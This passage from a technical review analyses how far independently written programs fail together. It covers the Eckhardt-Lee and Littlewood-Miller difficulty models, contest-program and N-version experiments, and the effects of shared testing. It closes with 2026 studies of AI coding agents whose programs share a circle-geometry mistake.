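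A small change to the earlier example shows how. Each method now has its own 1% of hard inputs.

| Inputs | Share of uses | θA | θB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for method A | 1% | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Hard for method B | 1% | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| All others | 98% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A program written with either method still fails with probability 0.00599. Two programs written with method A fail together with probability 0.0025. A pair with one program from each method fails together with probability 0.000011, less than a third of the 0.000036 that the product rule gives, because the second program is most reliable on the inputs where the first is least reliable.

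Nobody has shown that real methods behave like this. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of data. It was positive in the 1986 experiment and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second experiment rather contrived, and they see no way for an engineer to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

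Forced diversity can still pay when the correlation is positive. The square of θA − θB is never negative, and taking its average over inputs gives

E[θA × θB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²]).

The left side is the joint failure rate of a mixed pair, and the right side is the average of the joint failure rates of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If a manager has no reason to expect an all-A pair to be better or worse than an all-B pair, a mixed pair should do at least as well as either. Littlewood and Miller proved this for teams that work completely separately. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extended the proof to teams that share some influences.

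The inequality still allows a mixed pair to be worse than the better of the two unmixed pairs. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, two A programs may be the safer choice even though they tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues add that, conversely, two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses could beat any pairing of the two best methods. The choice depends on figures that managers usually don't have.

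Popov and colleagues argue that not knowing which method is better is a reason to force diversity. They consider a worst case in which, whenever the better program of a pair fails, the other one fails too. The pair is then only as reliable as its better program, so it misses a reliability target only if both programs miss it. Suppose that programs written with method A miss the target 10% of the time and those written with method B 30%. If one team must use each method, the pair has a 3% chance of missing the target. If the teams choose freely, with even odds, each program has a 20% chance of missing and the pair has a 4% chance. Free choice gives the pair a lower chance of missing than forced diversity only if each team would pick the better method more than about 63% of the time. If both teams knew that A was better, they could both use it, and the pair would miss only 1% of the time.

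The case for different methods is weaker when programs vote by majority. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best allocation of methods among three voting programs. Suppose that 3% of inputs are awkward and fall into three equally common types, and that programs handle all other inputs correctly. All programs written with method A fail on types 1 and 2, those written with B on types 2 and 3, and those written with C on types 1 and 3. With three A programs, the vote would fail on 2% of inputs. With one program from each method, it would fail on the full 3%, because every awkward input defeats two of the three. The same three mixed programs would never fail in a system that needs only one correct answer.

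Littlewood and Miller found a rule for systems that need only one program to answer correctly. If the methods are equally good and there are fewer methods than programs, the designer should use every method and divide the programs among them as evenly as possible. Five programs written with three methods should be split two, two and one, rather than three, one and one.

A manager can't tell from these results which differences between methods lead to different failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives some evidence from programs written by AI models. Changing the model reduced the overlap in failures more than changing the programming language did, especially among stronger models. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

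Many safety systems have two channels whose sensors use different physical principles, so one physical fault is less likely to disable both. Littlewood and colleagues argue that this gives no assurance about design mistakes, because the programmers of both channels may find the same plant emergency hard to handle.

### What the population of programs means

All these averages cover possible programs, most of which don't exist. Eckhardt and Lee suggest thinking of an actual group of programmers who could each write a program to the specification, or of imaginary repetitions of one project. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five inputs and four possible programs. The percentage beside each program is the chance that a team will write it, and 1 marks a failure.

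| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uses | 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| Program 1 (10%) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 (20%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 (40%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 (30%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Input 4 has a difficulty of 0.7 because programs 1, 2 and 3 fail on it and a team has a 70% chance of writing one of them. A random program fails on 0.58% of uses, and a random pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate the product rule gives.

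If the teams had better training or different tools, the percentages beside the programs would change, and so would every value of θ. Difficulty therefore depends on how people develop programs as well as on the input. This partly answers the objection from Toups and colleagues that hardness depends on who is attempting the task, because the model includes that dependence. In the model, θ has a definite value only for a stated population of builders.

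The choice of population also affects what counts as difficulty, and therefore how much shared failure difficulty can explain. Programmers who attended similar schools and use the same reference books may have the same blind spots. Salako and Strigini note that the model can represent these blind spots as inputs with high θ, while still treating the programs as separate draws. In a population limited to those programmers, their common misconception is part of the difficulty. In a wider population that includes programmers trained elsewhere, two programmers from the same school would fail together more often than θ² predicts, and the excess would be residual dependence.

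The model's predictions depend on the variance of θ, which is hard to estimate. Estimating θ for even one input takes many separately written programs. Later experiments had enough of them to try, but an ordinary project never does. Popov and Littlewood therefore call the model essentially conceptual in *The Effect of Testing on the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004).

Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, give a bound that needs less information. Their model has a fixed list of possible mistakes, each affecting its own set of inputs. If a team makes mistake i with probability pᵢ and the affected inputs occur with probability qᵢ, one program fails at an average rate equal to the sum of pᵢqᵢ. Both teams make mistake i with probability pᵢ², so a pair fails at an average rate equal to the sum of pᵢ²qᵢ. This can't exceed the single-program rate multiplied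 by the largest pᵢ. So if no mistake is likelier than one in ten, a pair fails on average at most a tenth as often as one program. An engineer still has to estimate the largest pᵢ, but doesn't have to assume that the programs fail independently. The model does assume that each mistake affects separate inputs, which Popov and Strigini admit is false, though they think it makes little difference to their main results.

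### One pair and the average pair

The two programs a company buys can behave very differently from the average pair. In the miniature world, programs 2 and 3 fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second adds no protection. Program 4 never fails on the same input as any of the others, and two random draws have a 42% chance of pairing it with one of them, even though the average pair fails together 110 times as often as independence predicts.

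In the 1986 data, too, the high average rate of joint failure came from fewer than a quarter of the program pairs. Popov and colleagues looked at all 162 pairs with one program from each university. The two programs failed together more often than the product rule predicts in only 36 pairs. In another 54, both programs sometimes failed, but never on the same input. In the remaining 72, at least one program never failed.

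This doesn't refute Eckhardt and Lee, whose theorem concerns the average over many draws. They compare a pair that never fails together to a coin landing heads twice in a row, which doesn't prove the coin is biased. Many of the pairs also failed too rarely to show whether their failures were independent. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 inputs would fail together once in ten billion if they were independent, and a million tests can't detect a rate that low.

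Popov and colleagues also question whether it is worth measuring how far failures depart from independence. The average cross-university pair failed together 30 times as often as the product rule predicts, but only 1/64 as often as the average single program failed. Both ratios describe the same data, but they lead to different predictions for more reliable programs. If each program's failure rate fell by a factor of 100, the first ratio would give a joint failure rate of about one in a billion and the second about one in ten million. No theory predicts which ratio, if either, would stay the same.

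The benefit also depends on how long the system has to work. A pair from the 1986 experiment was 64 times less likely to fail than a single program over one input, but only about ten times less likely over 10,000 inputs. If we take the million tests at face value, 78% of single programs would eventually fail, compared with 22% of pairs, a reduction of 3.5 times. Almost any program with a fault will fail if it runs long enough, so the benefit over a long life depends on the chance that the two programs have no fault in common.

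### Teams that are not fully separate

The model's other main assumption is that nothing influences both teams in ways that vary from one project to the next. Salako and Strigini think this is unlikely to hold in practice. A client may move the deadline for both teams, or the project manager may send both the same correction or the same test cases.

Suppose that 30% of programs written to a tight deadline fail on a certain input, as do 10% of those written to a relaxed one, and that each deadline is equally likely. The input's overall difficulty, θ, is 0.2, so the product rule gives a probability of 0.04 that two programs both fail. But if both teams always have the same deadline, the true probability is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.05. This exceeds θ² even though the input is known, so it is residual dependence. It would disappear if each team's deadline were set independently.

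The general formula has one more term than Littlewood and Miller's:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + the average, over inputs, of the covariance that common influences create.

If both teams develop their programs in the same way, the extra term can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee's warning is then even stronger, because complete separation was the most favourable case. If the teams use different methods, the extra term can be negative. For example, a manager could let the teams choose their own algorithms as long as they choose different ones, which might help them avoid making the same mistakes.

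An experiment on a single project would miss much of this. If every team had the tight deadline, the input above would look harder, with θ = 0.3, and the product rule would appear to hold. Researchers would see the deadline's influence only by comparing several projects with different deadlines.

Contact between teams can make a pair of programs more reliable even when it makes their failures much more dependent. Suppose two isolated teams work from an unclear specification, and their programs each fail on an input independently with probability 0.2, so both fail with probability 0.04. The manager then sends both teams a clarification. Each program's chance of failing drops to 0.05, but the teams now understand the problem in the same way, and when one program fails the other fails 60% of the time. Both programs now fail with probability 0.03, down from 0.04.

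## Larger sets of human-written programs and what testing leaves behind

Programming contests attract thousands of programs written to one specification, enough to estimate the difficulty function, θ, for each input. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004) did this with more than six thousand programs in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*. They ran every program on the same inputs and recorded each result as a failure or a success in a failure matrix, with one column per program and one row per input. The share of failures in a row estimates θ for that input.

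Some of the columns were identical, usually because the programmers had made the same mistake. But θ was fairly flat, meaning that no inputs were much harder than the rest. Bentley and colleagues concluded from this low variance that a second program would help almost as much as if failures were independent. They note that the problem was relatively simple.

Among thousands of programmers, many can make the same mistake even if it rarely affects both programs in a pair. If one programmer in 200 makes it, about 30 of 6,000 programs will contain it, but only one in 40,000 randomly chosen pairs will, on average, have it in both programs.

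### A gain that levels off

*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs for a single specification. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), covered about sixty specifications. The programs came from the Online Judge, a website that checks submissions from around the world and usually replies "Correct" or "Wrong Answer". Van der Meulen kept only each author's first attempt, because an author's later attempts tend to fail in similar ways.

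To see how the benefit of a second program depends on quality, he discarded the worst programs step by step. At each step he compared the average failure rate of single programs with that of pairs, counting a pair as failed only when both programs were wrong. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable programs, a pair failed about 100 times less often than a single program, a far smaller gain than independence predicts.

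Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, offers an explanation. Let p be the failure rate of each program and β the proportion of one program's faults that the other also contains. If shared faults cause failures as often as other faults do, they make both programs fail at a rate of about βp. The remaining faults have to coincide by chance:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

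The second term dominates when the programs are poor, so their failures look independent. As the programs improve, the first term comes to dominate and the gain levels off at 1/β. Bishop finds that a β of 0.01 fits the contest data.

| Failure rate of one program | Gain from a second program if independent | Gain if β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 times | 9 times |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 50 times |
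| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 91 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times | 99 times |

The hundredfold gain is also partly because contest programs tend to be either right or badly wrong. Van der Meulen analysed 11,519 C and C++ programs written for one problem. Of these, 5,368 made no errors, 5,901 failed on more than a tenth of the inputs, and only 250 fell in between. Once the 5,901 bad programs are removed, 96% of the rest are correct. Even if all 250 flawed programs failed on the same inputs, a random pair would fail 22 times less often than a single program, because one of the two would usually be correct.

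Writing the two programs in different languages gave a modest further gain. The languages were C, C++ and Pascal, which are fairly similar, so the result is weak evidence about languages that differ more. The programs were also very short, averaging 37 lines for the problem above. Van der Meulen lists their size among the weaknesses of his method, along with the lack of experimental control and the unusual way contestants debug.

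### Twenty programs for NASA and 34 in Hong Kong

Two experiments, 17 years apart, used a larger program from aircraft navigation. It estimates a craft's acceleration from eight sensors, and must detect failed sensors and continue without them. NASA sponsored the first experiment in 1985. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, studied twenty versions that sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. Like Knight and Leveson's results, theirs rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The teams had trouble with the specification. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*, a report on how they worked, reproduces more than 200 questions they asked about it.

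In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong each wrote the same program from a corrected specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) compared these programs with an earlier set.

| | NASA | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 20 | 34 |
| Programs with no failures in the final test | 7 | 30 |
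| Test cases | 920,746 | 100,000 |
| Exactly two programs failed together | 21,173 | 57 |
| Three or more failed together | 372 | 0 |
| Coincident failures per 100,000 test cases | 2,340 | 57 |

Cai and colleagues attribute the Hong Kong programs' better results to the stable specification, better teaching and a better-controlled process. They also calculate that the average Hong Kong program was 50 times more reliable than the average NASA program, which seems too high. They give the NASA failure rate as 6.9%, but they also report almost 100,000 failures in total across the NASA programs, which is well under 1% per program. The Hong Kong rate was 0.14%, so the true gap is probably closer to fivefold. Coincident failures fell much further, by a factor of about 40.

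The Hong Kong failures came from only four programs, and one of them, program 32, failed just twice. The published counts sort the test cases by how many sensors had already failed and whether another failed during the test, with a separate category for exceptional cases. These counts are enough to calculate two baselines for the other three programs. One multiplies their overall failure rates, and the other multiplies their rates within each category and adds the results.

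| Pair | Expected from overall rates | Expected from rates within categories | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8.3 | 23.5 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37.3 | 18.1 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 0 |

Programs 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as their overall failure rates predict. Nearly all of the excess disappears within categories, because both programs failed mainly when a sensor had just broken. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes this pattern.

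Programs 29 and 34 show the opposite. Their total number of coincident failures looks unremarkable, but all of them occurred in the exceptional cases, where chance would produce only 18. The two programs had different faults, but both faults appeared when the program judged sensors on more than two of the instrument's four faces to be bad. The excess could come from residual dependence or from a mix of easy and hard cases within the exceptional category.

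Program 34 took part in every coincident failure. Its programmers had hard-coded some intermediate results for particular test data instead of computing them, and Cai and colleagues rate it the worst of the set. Without it there would have been no coincident failures, fewer than the 17 expected if the programs failed independently.

Cai and colleagues estimate that three versions together are 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one. Their calculation counts each failing pair in only one group of three, but each pair belongs to 32 such groups. After correcting this, the average group of three voting by majority would fail about 460 times less often than the average single program. That is still an excellent result, although it is based on 57 coincident failures.

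### Testing on one suite or two

The Hong Kong programs all had to pass the same set of about 1,200 acceptance tests, whereas Knight and Leveson gave each program its own set. Popov and Littlewood extended the difficulty model to show how a shared test suite affects a pair of programs. They assumed that the tester notices every failure and that the programmers completely fix every fault that caused it.

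Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a random program still fails on input x after testing on suite t, and let ζ(x) be the average of ξ over all the suites that a tester might have used. Then

P(both fail on x, separate suites) = ζ(x)²

P(both fail on x, shared suite) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where the variance is over the random choice of suite T. It is zero only if every suite would have been equally effective for that input.

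Suppose that 20% of programs contain a certain fault that makes them fail on x, and that half of all suites would expose it.

| Testing | One program fails on x | Both fail on x | Second fails, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| A separate suite for each program | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| One shared suite | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Both suites on both programs | 5% | 1% | 20% |

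If two programs contain the same fault and a shared test suite misses it, the fault remains in both. With separate suites, one of them may catch it. Each program is equally reliable either way, but the pair fails twice as often after shared testing.

Popov and Littlewood recommend running both suites on both programs when tests are expensive to write but cheap to run. Each program then gets the other's tests as well as its own, so the pair can't be less reliable than with separate suites. In the example, the pair is no more reliable, but each program fails half as often. Separate suites make more sense when running tests is the main expense.

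The comparison is also less clear when the teams use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which could be negative if test suites that work well on one method's programs work badly on the other's. A shared suite would then give the more reliable pair. Popov and Littlewood don't know how realistic this is.

Testing two programs against each other carries a different risk because it can't detect identical wrong outputs. Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs, both fail on 0.1%, and their outputs always match when both fail. Even unlimited testing of this kind would leave both programs failing on that 0.1%. Each program would fail a tenth as often as before, but the pair would be no more reliable than before, and the second program would add no reliability to the first.

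### Which faults survive

Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first. How easily a test finds a mistake is different from how many programmers make it, so the faults that remain after testing are not necessarily the ones that most teams share.

Bishop's model gives each possible mistake a probability of getting into a program and, separately, a place in the order in which testing removes mistakes. Suppose there are ten common mistakes, each made by 20% of teams, and 100 rare ones, each made by 2%. An average program then starts with four faults, and testing removes two.

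| Testing | Faults left in each program | Of these, also in the other program | Proportion shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.44 | 11% |
| Separate suites, faults found at random | 2 | 0.11 | 5.5% |
| Shared suite, common and rare mistakes found equally often | 2 | 0.22 | 11% |
| Shared suite, only rare mistakes found | 2 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Shared suite, only common mistakes found | 2 | 0.04 | 2% |

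The faults left after testing are more widely shared only if testing finds rare mistakes first. Even then, the number of shared faults doesn't go up. A pair of programs becomes slightly more reliable, while each program alone improves much more, so the second program adds less reliability than it did before testing.

There is little evidence on which row is realistic. In contest data that Bishop examined, most mistakes appeared in between 0.1% and 1% of programs. This range held regardless of how many inputs a mistake affected, except for mistakes that affected a very large share of inputs. That would support the third row. He sees little correlation in the 1986 data either, but there he treated faults as the same only if their failure rates were similar. Knight and Leveson's straight-line mistake caused far more failures in one program than in another, so his method would miss some of the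 sharing.

In the UCLA counts, identical faults made up a larger share after acceptance than before, which hints at the fourth row. The Hong Kong project suggests the opposite. During development, 13 of the 34 programs set the instrument's display mode wrongly, and seven crashed or failed badly because the programmers had not initialised variables properly. The acceptance tests exposed these mistakes, and the later test found only six faults, in four programs. The display was one of the simplest parts of the program, and Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid too little attention to it. Mistakes can therefore be common even when the task is easy, and a good set of tests will catch many of them.

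### Three ordinary programs or one good one

A customer who can afford three ordinary programs could spend the money on one excellent program instead. In 1997 Les Hatton argued that three programs voting by majority may be the better buy, even though their failures are dependent, and that their advantage grows as the customer demands more reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reply that his argument depends on the assumption that the ratio of one program's failure rate to that of the majority vote rises as programs improve.

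They looked for this pattern in the 1986 programs by removing the worst ones, as a stand-in for better development. The ratio fell from 19 with all 27 programs to 7 after they removed the four worst, then climbed unevenly to 92 after they removed 15. This broadly supports Hatton, but the evidence at the top end is slight, because the ratio of 92 works out to just four coincident failures in a million inputs.

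The NASA data suggested the opposite. Littlewood and colleagues compared the ratio across six conditions, which differed in how many sensors had already failed and whether another failed during the test.

| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the test | One program fails, per million | Vote of three fails, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
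| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

Voting helped least where the programs were most reliable. This is a weak test of Hatton's claim, because the rows compare the same programs under different conditions, whereas his claim is about better programs. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. They conclude only that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve, so nobody can assume that several versions will always be better value.

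In the table, the vote failed most often in the last row, where single programs also failed most often. But a larger share of failures coincided in the easier conditions. In the first row, when one program failed, a second had an 8% to 23% chance of failing too. In the fifth row, the chance was 0.5% to 1.6%. One possible reason is that a single faulty program produced more than half of all the NASA failures, and the other two programs in a trio can outvote it.

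If the gain levels off, as it did with the contest programs, then in Hatton's choice three programs are the better buy only if spending the whole budget on one would reduce its failure rate by less than voting does. In ordinary commercial work, a single program may not have to improve much to match voting. Van der Meulen describes a 1988 experiment in which Anderson and colleagues added several kinds of protection, including backup versions of program components, to a command-and-control system built by professional programmers. These measures masked 74% of failures, roughly a fourfold improvement.

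## AI coding agents given the 1986 specification

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the launch-interceptor specification from the 1986 experiment to AI coding agents. A coding agent is software that lets a language model write, run and correct code with little human help. They used five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and OpenCode) with various models and three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). They requested one program from each of 69 combinations of agent, model and language.

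Twelve combinations produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong output on at least one of 200 acceptance cases. The other 48 went on to the main test, where each ran on the same million random inputs. A reference program supplied the correct outputs.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The average program failed on 387.44 inputs and the worst on 10,469. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if programs failed independently. This gives a z of 29.20, above the 2.58 needed to reject independence.

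Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested it on all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average group failed on 130.99 inputs, about a third as many as the average single program, and 11,844 groups never failed.

### One mistake in eighteen programs

The paper doesn't list each program's failures, but its summary statistics are detailed enough to reconstruct them almost completely.

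| Number of programs | Inputs on which each one fails |
|---|---|
| 27 | None |
| 16 | The same 419 |
| 1 | Those 419 and about 550 others |
| 1 | Those 419 and about 10,050 others |
| 2 | The same 10, none of them among the 419 |
| 1 | About 435, on which no other program fails |

This pattern reproduces the published baseline, the average for groups of three, and the number of groups that never failed. Nearly all the overlap comes from one set of inputs, on which 18 of the 48 programs fail together.

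Some programs failed on the same inputs even though they came from different agents or were written in different languages. Of the sixteen programs that fail on exactly the same 419 inputs, eight are in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs with identical failures. In 87 of those pairs the programs came from different agents, and in 81 they were in different languages.

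The shared mistake concerns two conditions that test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle often contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 8, because a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them all. The circle through all three has a radius of 13, so a program with this mistake reports that they don't fit.

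Long, flat triangles like this one are common among random points, yet the mistake affected only about one input in 2,400. A likely reason is that an input can contain up to 100 points and each condition needs only one suitable set of three, so a wrong verdict on one set seldom matters if another set meets the condition. The low failure rate also explains why so many of these programs passed the acceptance test. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases.

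Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) raises the question of whether the programs' failures would still be correlated after the first few mistakes were fixed. In the reconstruction, repairing only the circle mistake in all eighteen programs would leave ten coincident failures, about the number expected if the programs failed independently. This suggests that the rejection of independence depends on that single geometric mistake. But the total would hide some remaining dependence, because all ten failures would come from two programs that always fail together.

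### Why voting helped anyway

Of the groups of three, 5,406 fail on the 419 shared inputs because at least two of their members have the circle mistake. Another 46 fail on ten inputs because they contain both of the programs that fail on those inputs. The remaining 11,844 never fail, because no two of their members fail on the same input.

About 230 of the average program's 387 failures were outside the 419 shared inputs, mostly because of the worst program, and voting eliminated nearly all of them. The other 157 were on the shared inputs, where voting reduced the average only to 131. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this small reduction for inputs on which a large minority of programs fail. With 37.5% of programs failing on the shared inputs, a vote of three still fails on 31% of them.

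The statistical test compares the overlap in failures with what chance would produce, but an engineer deciding whether to use three programs needs the voting result, which compares them with one. If the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million. The actual failure rate was more than 400 times higher, but still only a third of the rate for one program.

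Other ways of combining the programs would have helped more. All three members have the circle mistake in only 816 groups, or 5%. In the other groups, at least one member is always right, so an alarm that compared the three outputs would have sounded whenever the vote failed.

### Comparing the agents with the students

Coincident failures were 3.7 times the baseline for the agents' programs in 2026 and ten times the baseline for the students' programs in 1986. Judging by other figures, though, the agents' programs seem to have overlapped more than the students' did.

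| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that failed at least once | 21 | 21 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures expected | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Share of all failures that coincided | 20% | 41% |
| Average failures for a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

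The average agent-written program failed about half as often as the average student program, but a vote of three agent-written programs failed more often than a vote of three student programs. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19 for the student programs in 1986 and by a factor of three for the agent-written programs in 2026.

The ratio to the baseline doesn't reflect this because it counts a coincident failure once, whether two programs fail or eighteen. The ratio also depends heavily on failure rates. The worst agent-written program accounts for more than half of all failures, and pairs that include it contribute about three-quarters of the baseline. Without that program, the baseline would drop from 115 to 31 but the 429 coincident failures would remain, so the ratio would rise from 3.7 to 14 with no change in the other programs.

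The excess over the baseline also depends on the number of programs. Ron and colleagues counted the same 419 coincident failures within each language, which was 17.5 times the baseline for Python, 85 times for Rust and 155 times for Pascal. They attribute the lower excess in the full set to its greater variety. A simpler explanation is that chance alone should produce more overlap among 48 programs than among 13, because they form many more pairs, while most of the observed overlap stays on the same 419 inputs.

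The test inputs also differed. The 1986 coordinates were rounded, so points fairly often fell in an exactly straight line. Shape of Code reprints a line of code from the 2026 generator that draws coordinates between −100 and 100 without rounding. Unless another part of the generator adds special cases, the agents' programs would almost never have received the exactly straight lines that several students mishandled.

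### Hard inputs and ambiguous instructions

Ron and colleagues trace many shared failures to parts of the specification that are "hard or ambiguous". Difficulty and ambiguity are separate problems. A hard input still has a definite correct output, but if the specification is ambiguous, two programs may follow it in different ways, and one counts as failing only because the reference program follows the other reading.

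The circle condition is hard, although it only tests whether three points fit inside a circle of radius 8. In the example above, it is easy to draw such a circle around them.

The angle conditions are ambiguous. One of them holds if the angle formed by three points is smaller than 180 degrees (π radians) by more than a given amount, ε. A program can check whether the angle is less than π − ε, as the reference program does, or measure the angle from the other side and check whether it is greater than π + ε. These checks are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results because the programs must use a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, with a tolerance that grows with the size of the numbers.

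Suppose ε is 0.1 and the tolerance is one part in a million. The first check compares numbers near 3.04, so its tolerance is about 3.04 millionths, and the second compares numbers near 3.24, so its tolerance is about 3.24 millionths. If an angle exceeds the limit by 3.1 millionths of a radian, the first check treats the angle and the limit as different, while the second treats them as equal. Some programs written with the model Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second check and were therefore counted as wrong in the experiment.

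If most agents had chosen the second check, the failure matrix would have shown widespread shared failure even though only the reference program was unusual. Adding more programs wouldn't solve that problem. Someone would have to decide what the specification means and reword it. Until then, disagreement between programs can reveal the ambiguity, and Ron and colleagues propose automating the search for such ambiguities.

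However, ambiguity was a minor cause of shared failure in this experiment. The circle mistake accounts for 419 of the 429 coincident failures, leaving at most ten for the angle conditions. Ron and colleagues conclude that the shared faults repeatedly trace back to weaknesses in the specification. This overstates the role of the specification's wording, unless they count difficult geometry as a weakness.

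The experiment can't show why so many models made the circle mistake. They may have been trained on overlapping text, or the mistake may come from a shortcut that would tempt any programmer. Each combination also produced only one program, so the number of programs with the mistake might change in a second run.

### Jones's checks with other inputs

Derek Jones, who writes Shape of Code, obtained the data from Ron and repeated parts of the analysis. His baselines were 6 coincident failures for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust, and his observed counts were 426, 424 and 424. The paper gives an observed count of 419 for each language, and lower baselines. Jones's later posts refer to 59 and 56 programs instead of 48, so he may have used a different version of the data. Both sets of figures lead to the same conclusion.

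The difference matters more for claims about particular agents. According to the paper, Codex was the only agent whose accepted programs never failed. Jones's data include one Codex program with 421 failures and another with more than 10,000, so the published result is weak evidence that Codex avoids the shared mistake.

He also found 14 programs with exactly 421 failures each and tested two of them, one from Claude Code and one from Codex, on five new sets of a million inputs.

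| Test set | Claude Code, Rust | Codex, Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 421 | 421 |
| New set 1 | 432 | 431 |
| New set 2 | 374 | 372 |
| New set 3 | 404 | 402 |
| New set 4 | 424 | 424 |
| New set 5 | 452 | 451 |

The counts rise and fall together but aren't always equal, so Shape of Code infers that the programs' mistakes differ slightly. Two programs that look identical after a million tests can therefore still differ on a few inputs, though here the difference is too small for the second program to be much of a safeguard.

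Changing how often different kinds of input occur had a much larger effect. In Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), Jones moved the random points closer together, which cut the average distance between two points from 104 to 73. The failure rates of three programs rose to as much as 3.9 times their original level, while new random sets drawn in the original way changed the counts by only about 10–20%. A Python program he also tested failed less often when the points were closer. The 429 coincident failures were therefore observed under one artificial usage distribution, and nobody knows how often a real radar would produce such inputs.

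### A wider test on 224 problems

A single mistake can determine the result of an experiment that uses only one specification. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems. They asked twelve models for programs in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. They collected five programs for each combination of problem, model, language and prompt, or about 200,000 in total.

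The team discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% were partly correct. The team had left out problems that most models found very easy or very hard, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday programming. The study also included none of the largest models available.

To measure dependence, the team compared the tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If the programs failed Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, independence predicts

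E = Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

shared failures. Their score, Z, is the difference between the observed and expected numbers divided by the standard deviation. Suppose each program fails three of ten tests. Chance would produce 0.9 shared failures with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the programs fail the same three tests, Z is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7 = 3. If they share none, it is about −1.3.

The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more aligned on edge cases. Much of the increase comes from the measure itself, so it is limited evidence that shared failure is concentrated in unusual inputs.

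Two programs with identical failures always score √(T − 1) on T tests, so the highest possible Z grows with the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, so the maximum scores are about 3 and 4.4. Dividing each average Z by its maximum gives correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77. Failures may still be somewhat more aligned on edge cases, but the difference is much smaller than the two Z scores suggest.

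The expected number is also based on the assumption that every test in a category is equally hard. A positive Z may therefore reflect only differences in difficulty, which the study can't separate from residual dependence.

### Same-model and mixed-model votes

A single program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, a vote of three programs did so 90% of the time, and a vote of five 91%. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated the improvement from each kind of vote as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

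| What the programs had in common | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Same kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |

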